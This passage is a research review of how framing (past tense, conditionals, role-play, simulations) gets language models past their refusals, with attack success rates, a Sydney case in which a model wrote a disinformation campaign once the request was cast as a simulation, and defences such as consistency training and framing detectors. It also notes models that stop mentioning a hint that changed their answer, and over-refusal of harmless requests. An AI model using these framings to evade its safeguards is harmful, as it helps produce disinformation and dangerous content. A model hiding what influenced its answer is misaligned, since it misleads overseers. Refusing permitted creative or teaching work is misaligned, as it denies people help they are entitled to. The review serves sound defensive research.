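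The effect persisted in models from late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa and put each into several tenses, in English and Hausa. These were the attack success rates in English.

| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
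| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

The future tense now lowered success instead of raising it, which fits the idea that developers had covered speculative requests better than historical ones. The drop could also come from the change in requests. Success in the present tense was already high, so many of the requests may have been mild. One concerns cheating in exams, and a teacher might well ask how students did that five years ago. Requests about information operations, such as election interference, had the highest rate of safe responses, 42% across all tenses and both languages, but Said and Sani don't break this down by tense. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense prompts also worked better than future-tense ones on image generators.

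### Commands, questions and training data

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) extended the past-tense result to other grammatical forms and came closest to testing the inference from over-refusal to jailbreaks. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other forms, including statements, conditionals and questions in different tenses, and sent them to 16 open models. The conditional form had the highest success rate on every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above the command. Both forms had ten attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

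A probe trained to recognise harmful requests from the models' hidden states was only about 70% accurate, where chance is 50%, but its accuracy was similar for every grammatical form. This suggests that the models were not simply failing to detect harm in unfamiliar grammar.

The researchers then searched Gemma 2 2B's hidden states for features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text, and found one that responded to commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered when the request was worded differently. Amplifying randomly chosen features caused refusals only 18% of the time. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests.

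In this model, suppressing the feature prevented refusal far less reliably than adding it caused refusal. On 100 harmful commands that the model had refused, suppression removed the refusal in 23% of cases and produced harmful content in only 8%. Rewriting the same requests as conditionals had a larger effect, succeeding in 24 of 100 cases, so the feature accounts for only part of the effect of wording.

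The cue may come from training data. In three open collections, between 59% and 87% of the prompts at each training stage ended in a command rather than a question. To test whether this matters, Klerings and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with different safety examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
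|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusals learned from commands carried over well to statements, partly to past-tense questions and hardly at all to conditionals. Training on varied examples largely removed these gaps, which is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that the wording of refusal examples determines how far refusal extends. The paper describes the result as a fall in the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%, but those figures are for conditionals alone. After training on varied examples, plain commands had the highest success rate, at 23%, so the worst case fell from 85% to 23%. The researchers suggest this happened because the model still saw mostly commands in its ordinary training and now had fewer examples of refusing them.

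By analogy, including stories and leaked reports in the refusal examples should help models refuse misinformation framed in those ways more reliably. The analogy is imperfect because changing a command to a question doesn't alter the facts of the request, whereas a leak adds supposed evidence and a story can change which response is appropriate.

### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock refusals in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. A model with no safety training can also look fairly safe if its answer starts with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending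 on the phrase, when the researchers made it start with a refusal.

To find out where training had changed the model, they took harmful answers and compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base versions at each token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the safety-trained model gives a possible next token, q is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, a refusal word and an answering word. If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, then D = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If both models make the same predictions later in the answer, D is 0 there. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

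Qi and colleagues think ordinary training produces this pattern because people rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct it, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it isn't penalized for continuing one. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

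A framing could exploit this by changing how an answer would normally begin. A story opens with a scene and a summary of a leaked report opens with its findings, so a refusal is a less natural start than it would be after a plain request. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements also fit this account, since role-play removed most of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests at the point where the answer begins. But the account mainly explains why a model continues once it has started to comply. It doesn't explain why the framing made the model less likely to begin with a refusal, which could be due to a missing cue, an unfamiliar kind of prompt or a stronger tendency to help.

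Later work confirms that an answer's opening words affect whether a model refuses, but suggests that they don't act as a simple switch. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first tokens of answers from a base model, Olmo 3 7B. Starting with an apology made the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Two openings that used the same everyday word but different punctuation and spacing led to harmful responses 42.4% and 0.2% of the time. With the safer one, the model tended to reason about the request before answering. The paper also showed that editing the training data and retraining can make an arbitrary word trigger mathematical reasoning. That experiment did not test refusal, so it is only suggestive here.

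Kim and Kim's results count against a strong version of the first-words account. Their explanation-only models answered only 2% of the requests in one harmful set, even though their safety examples contained no stock refusals. Those models might still depend on an early warning instead of an early apology. Klerings and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse even after a harmful opening was still sensitive to grammar. Models also continue to represent harm after the first few words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn and inserted them partway through harmful answers. Harm became easier to detect in the hidden states at those tokens as the answers went on.

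### A simulated campaign in Sydney

Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, of the University of Technology Sydney, applied the first-words account to political disinformation in a 2025 article for *The Conversation*. They asked a commercial language model to create disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. When they presented the request as a simulation and gave the model a helpful marketing role, it wrote a campaign that misrepresented the Labor Party's pension policy as a kind of inheritance tax, with posts tailored to different platforms and suggested images.

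Tian and Rizoiu attribute this to shallow safety training and say that the model isn't truly aware of what is harmful. The example shows that the model's refusal could fail on a realistic political task, but it is weak evidence for that explanation. The article doesn't report success rates, the number of attempts or the probabilities of the model's first words. The claim about awareness is also hard to reconcile with the studies in which hidden states still distinguished harmful requests when refusal failed.

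The other explanations all predict the same pair of responses. The marketing role may have made the model more inclined to help. The safety examples may have included few simulations, or the new wording may have lacked a refusal cue. The model may also have learned that it can write things in simulations that it would otherwise refuse to write. Since the simulation and the role changed together, we can't tell from this example which of them mattered.

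To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time, over many requests. Keeping the simulation but removing the helpful role would test for competing objectives. Restoring an explicit mention of disinformation would test for a refusal cue. To test for limited generalisation, researchers could train the model to refuse other simulated campaigns and then try this one. To test the first-words account, they could keep the prompt the same but train the model to stop partway through harmful answers. If the model then began the campaign and abandoned it, the original failure would have depended on the earlier training having changed little beyond the opening words of its answers.

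## Training and detection methods that target framing

Remedies can also test the explanations for why framing works. If it works because refusal training contained too few framed requests, adding refusals of such requests to the training data should reduce the effect. If models refuse based on how a request sounds, training that scores the content of the answer should help. Both approaches have worked on requests for harmful instructions, but these results are limited evidence about causes because each remedy changes several things at once. There is also very little evidence on misinformation. Some remedies make models refuse more harmless requests, a problem here because novelists, teachers and reporters with real leaks use the same framings as propagandists.

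### Copying the answer to the plain request

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a framed prompt as it would to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Both start by pairing a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the framed one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

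The first version matches outputs. Researchers save the model's refusal of the plain request, then train the model to give that same refusal to the framed prompt. Nobody has to write new refusals when the company's rules change, because they come from the current model.

The second version matches internal states. At the tokens that both prompts share at their ends, training reduces the distance between the hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers:

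loss = average of ‖h(framed) − h(plain)‖²

Here h(plain) comes from the original model and stays fixed during training. If the state is (4, 3) for the plain prompt and (1, 1) for the framed one, the squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13, and training reduces it towards 0. Chowdhury and colleagues restored a similar lost difference by editing states while the model ran, whereas this method changes the model itself.

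The table shows attack success on two sets of jailbreak prompts, followed by the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Outputs matched | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| States matched | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
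| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Outputs matched | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| States matched | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Matching outputs stopped most of the jailbreaks that had worked, but Gemini then refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. Those prompts are written in the style of jailbreaks, so the model had probably learned to refuse prompts in that style. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts. The prompts were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers usually mix in to limit over-refusal. The experiment used Gemma, an open model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial one, but the researchers retrained Gemini and switched off its reasoning, so its results don't describe the public product.

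These results mostly support the idea that refusal training had covered too few framed requests. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on refusals from an older model. On ClearHarm, this worked better than output matching for Gemma 3 27B (6.1% versus 11.0%) but worse for Gemini (11.2% versus 2.9%). Examples of refused jailbreaks therefore seem to matter more than training the model to copy its own plain answer.

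Output matching can also change a model's responses without repairing its internal states. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, output matching moved Gemma 3 4B's states for the two prompts further apart. Restoring the lost difference is evidently not the only way to change a model's response to framing.

### Follow-ups on open models

Later studies disagree about how well output matching works. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried it on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Average attack success on ClearHarm was 35% before training and 36% after.

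Matching attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, worked better and lowered average attack success to 27%. Most of the drop came from two Gemma models, where attack success roughly halved, but on Qwen3 4B it rose from 6% to 27%.

Matching attention might help if a framing works by drawing the model's attention away from the request and towards the surrounding story. Gautam and colleagues tested this explanation on three open models, only one of which (Llama 3.1 8B) was among the five they had trained. Harmful framings did draw attention towards themselves, but about equally whether the model refused or complied, so the shift can't explain which attempts succeed. Matching attention worked on Gemma even though the explanation behind it failed a direct test on other models, so the remedy's success alone doesn't show why framings work.

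Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the saved refusals with live feedback. The model writes a new answer to the framed prompt at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and scores every token of that answer. The penalty for a token is:

δ = log(probability given the framed prompt) − log(probability given the plain request)

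Suppose the model being trained gives the first word of a story an 80% chance under the framing, while the frozen copy gives it 2% after the plain request. Then δ = ln(0.80 / 0.02), or about 3.7, and training makes that word less likely.

For jailbreaks, they tested three open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both the new method and ordinary output matching cut attack success from 32–38% to at most 4%. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on 97% of new requests without a defence, about 5% after output matching and almost none after the new method. The 5% is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives output matching an average defence rate of 87%.

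Output matching also badly damaged one of the models, gpt-oss-20b. Its accuracy on three general tests fell to single digits, and it refused many more harmless requests. A model this damaged will also resist jailbreaks, so a low attack success rate means little unless ordinary ability is tested too. The new method preserved much more of the model's ordinary ability.

Another risk is that a model stops mentioning an influence but still follows it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this when they gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. After output matching, both of the open models they tested were less likely to mention a hint that had changed their answer. Their alternative, rate matching, matches only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. If a model picks the hinted answer 40% of the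 time with the hint and 5% without it, training rewards answers that bring the 40% down towards 5%, but doesn't constrain their wording.

Rate matching looks better suited to reducing misinformation than copying whole answers. A developer could match how often a model endorses a false claim across framings and still let it write a story or discuss a leak. The method also doesn't need a plain prompt as a baseline, because the developer can use the lowest rate among several framed versions as the target. However, Imran and colleagues tested it only on sycophancy.

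The methods that copy a model's answer to the plain request work only if that answer is acceptable, and for misinformation it often isn't. GPT-5 granted about half of the plain requests in JailNewsBench, so even perfect copying would leave its jailbreak rate at about half. Copying would suit Gemini 3.0 Pro better, because it refused every direct request in the audit by Modi and colleagues. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes the more general point in its title. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding requests that the model had granted in their plain form.

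### A detector for unusual framings

A detector can flag a framed prompt without changing the model. Farzam and colleagues built one based on the distinction between a prompt's goal and its framing. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing prompts to create pairs that shared either a goal or a framing, but not both. Including the goals stated without framing, the dataset has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

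They then trained a small module to read the hidden states of a frozen model, meaning one whose own weights do not change. The module turns each state into a goal vector and a framing vector. Its main training objective has three parts:

loss = pair loss + 0.5 × overlap + reconstruction error

The pair loss is low when prompts with the same goal have similar goal vectors and prompts with different goals do not, and likewise for framings. The overlap is the squared dot product of the goal and framing vectors, which is 0 when they are at right angles. The reconstruction error measures how far the state rebuilt from the two vectors differs from the original, which penalizes lost information.

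The detector uses only the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues measured the normal range of framings on about 1,200 harmless prompts, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above the 95th percentile of that range. One version uses the model's last layer, and another uses whichever layer best separated harmful from harmless prompts in a small labelled sample. The table compares the second version's accuracy with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses the model's internal states.

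| Open model | JBShield | Framing detector | Framing detector, unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 89% | 75% |

The framing detector was more accurate than JBShield on every model, averaging 81% against 67%. The last-layer version averaged 73%. It did much better on the original jailbreaks from which the researchers built their collection, reaching 96% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% for JBShield and 60% for Llama Guard.

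The last column shows that accuracy fell on five of the eight models when the detector was tested on kinds of goal it had not seen, by 29 points on Qwen2.5 7B. A detector that responded only to framing should work equally well on those goals, so the framing vector probably still contains much information about the goal. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing account for 22% of the variation in that vector and differences in goal for 18%. Many of the harmless prompts also use the same film-script and novelist framings as the harmful ones, so the detector could hardly have told them apart by framing alone. If the detector does partly recognise harmful goals, it may flag fewer harmless requests from novelists, but the results are weaker evidence about framing.

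Misinformation was one of the goal categories in the collection, but Farzam and colleagues do not report results for each category.

Training the module takes about four hours per layer on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 128 hours for all 32 layers. Running it adds little computation. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The threshold implies that about 5% of harmless prompts like those in the reference set would trigger the alarm, though the paper reports only accuracy and F1 scores, not a measured false-alarm rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 90% of attacks, then among 100,000 prompts it would flag 90 attacks and about 5,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Such an alarm could reasonably trigger a closer check, but not an automatic refusal.

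The module also gives some evidence that models process a prompt's goal and framing partly separately. In the later half of the layers, where the researchers looked, the goal and framing signals peaked at different depths and were easier to separate near the output. The separation is incomplete, and for Mistral 7B the paper prints two conflicting sets of figures, one of which shows almost no separation. The results also don't show that a framing changes how much weight a model gives to harm, which the researchers' decision rule assumes.

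### Reasoning about written rules

Models often recognise a problem and comply anyway, so training them to apply written rules before they answer might help. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models this way, using a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the main steps. Developers add the company's written policy to a prompt and record a model's reasoning and answer. They discard unsafe answers, remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. They then train the model further with reinforcement learning.

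o3 was still sensitive to wording. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded like a plan. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a model can reason about rules and still depend on how a request sounds.

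Models can also fail to act on their own reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models correctly identified harmful prompts and leaned towards refusal for most of their reasoning, then lost that tendency just before they replied. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a similar loss at the start of the answer under role-play. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) proposes changing the order, so that the model first plans an answer and then checks whether the plan is safe. That should make the check depend less on the story around the request.

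The most direct test of whether rules hold up against unreal framings comes from robotics. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) put written rules in a model's prompt and tested them against attempts to persuade the model that the situation was not real. A reminder that the situation was real helped the model resist. With the best set of rules, the model gave the right judgement under every attack even without the reminder. The result is encouraging for alternate-reality framings, but it comes from prompting, not training. The reminder also suits robots because their actions always have real effects, whereas it would be false for a novelist's imagined world.

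### Safe partial answers

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from the choice between full help and refusal. The model learns to give a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s:

reward = h × s

Take a request for dangerous instructions. A complete answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe overview 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The overview wins, although it is less helpful than the full answer. (These scores are only an illustration.)

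Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two deployed models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. In the experimental models, the new training made responses safer when the user's intent was ambiguous but made little difference to safety when it was clearly malicious. In both comparisons, the model with the new training was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. This is fairly good evidence that refusal training had made models rely too much on apparent intent, which supports the refusal-cue explanation.

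Whether the approach works for misinformation is less clear, since misinformation is not among the topics the paper lists for its test prompts. A partial answer is also harder to define. Leaving out quantities makes instructions for an explosive less useful, but a fake article with fewer details is still fake. A safe response would have to take another form, such as a correction, an account of how the claim spread or a clearly labelled example.

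In two other studies, framing still made GPT-5 produce more false content. These were JailNewsBench and the audit by Modi and colleagues, where GPT-5 ran in Copilot. Safe-completion training therefore did not reliably remove the framing effect. The training may still have reduced it, but neither study tested a version of GPT-5 without the training for comparison.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) has the narrower aim of steering a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing its decision to refuse. That could help a novelist whose request the model refuses, but it would do little about a framed request that the model accepts.

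### Costs for novelists, teachers and journalists

The studies that train models to ignore framing mostly assume that the framing is a disguise. Han and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. The model trained by output matching wrote the scene. The model trained by their method refused, which they consider the better result. A screenwriter could fairly disagree, since scenes like this are common in crime dramas. The refusal is right only if the dialogue would help a real scammer more than an ordinary film would.

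After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally stayed in character but withheld the dangerous instructions, which is more useful to a writer than a flat refusal. It did this more often after state matching than after output matching. But state matching gave much weaker protection, and over half of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded. Irpan and colleagues also tried preference training, which also pushes the model away from its old answer to the framed prompt. This protected Gemini about as well as output matching but led it to refuse 36% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

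Teachers could lose more if models treated framed requests exactly like plain ones. GPT-5.5 would refuse about a third of the debate-coaching requests in DeflectBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 would still help, but they would almost always leave out the labels that made their responses to the coaching framing safer.

Journalists often need help with leaked material. When a reporter pastes in a leaked memo and asks for a summary, there is no plain version of the request whose answer the model could copy. Refusing would be unhelpful, and treating the memo as proven would be careless. The better response is to summarise the memo, attribute its claims to it and say that they are unverified. This would also be of little use to a propagandist who adopts an insider framing to get a false claim stated as fact. Developers could reward such responses by scoring them for attribution and accuracy,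 but none of the studies above reports testing this on leaked documents.
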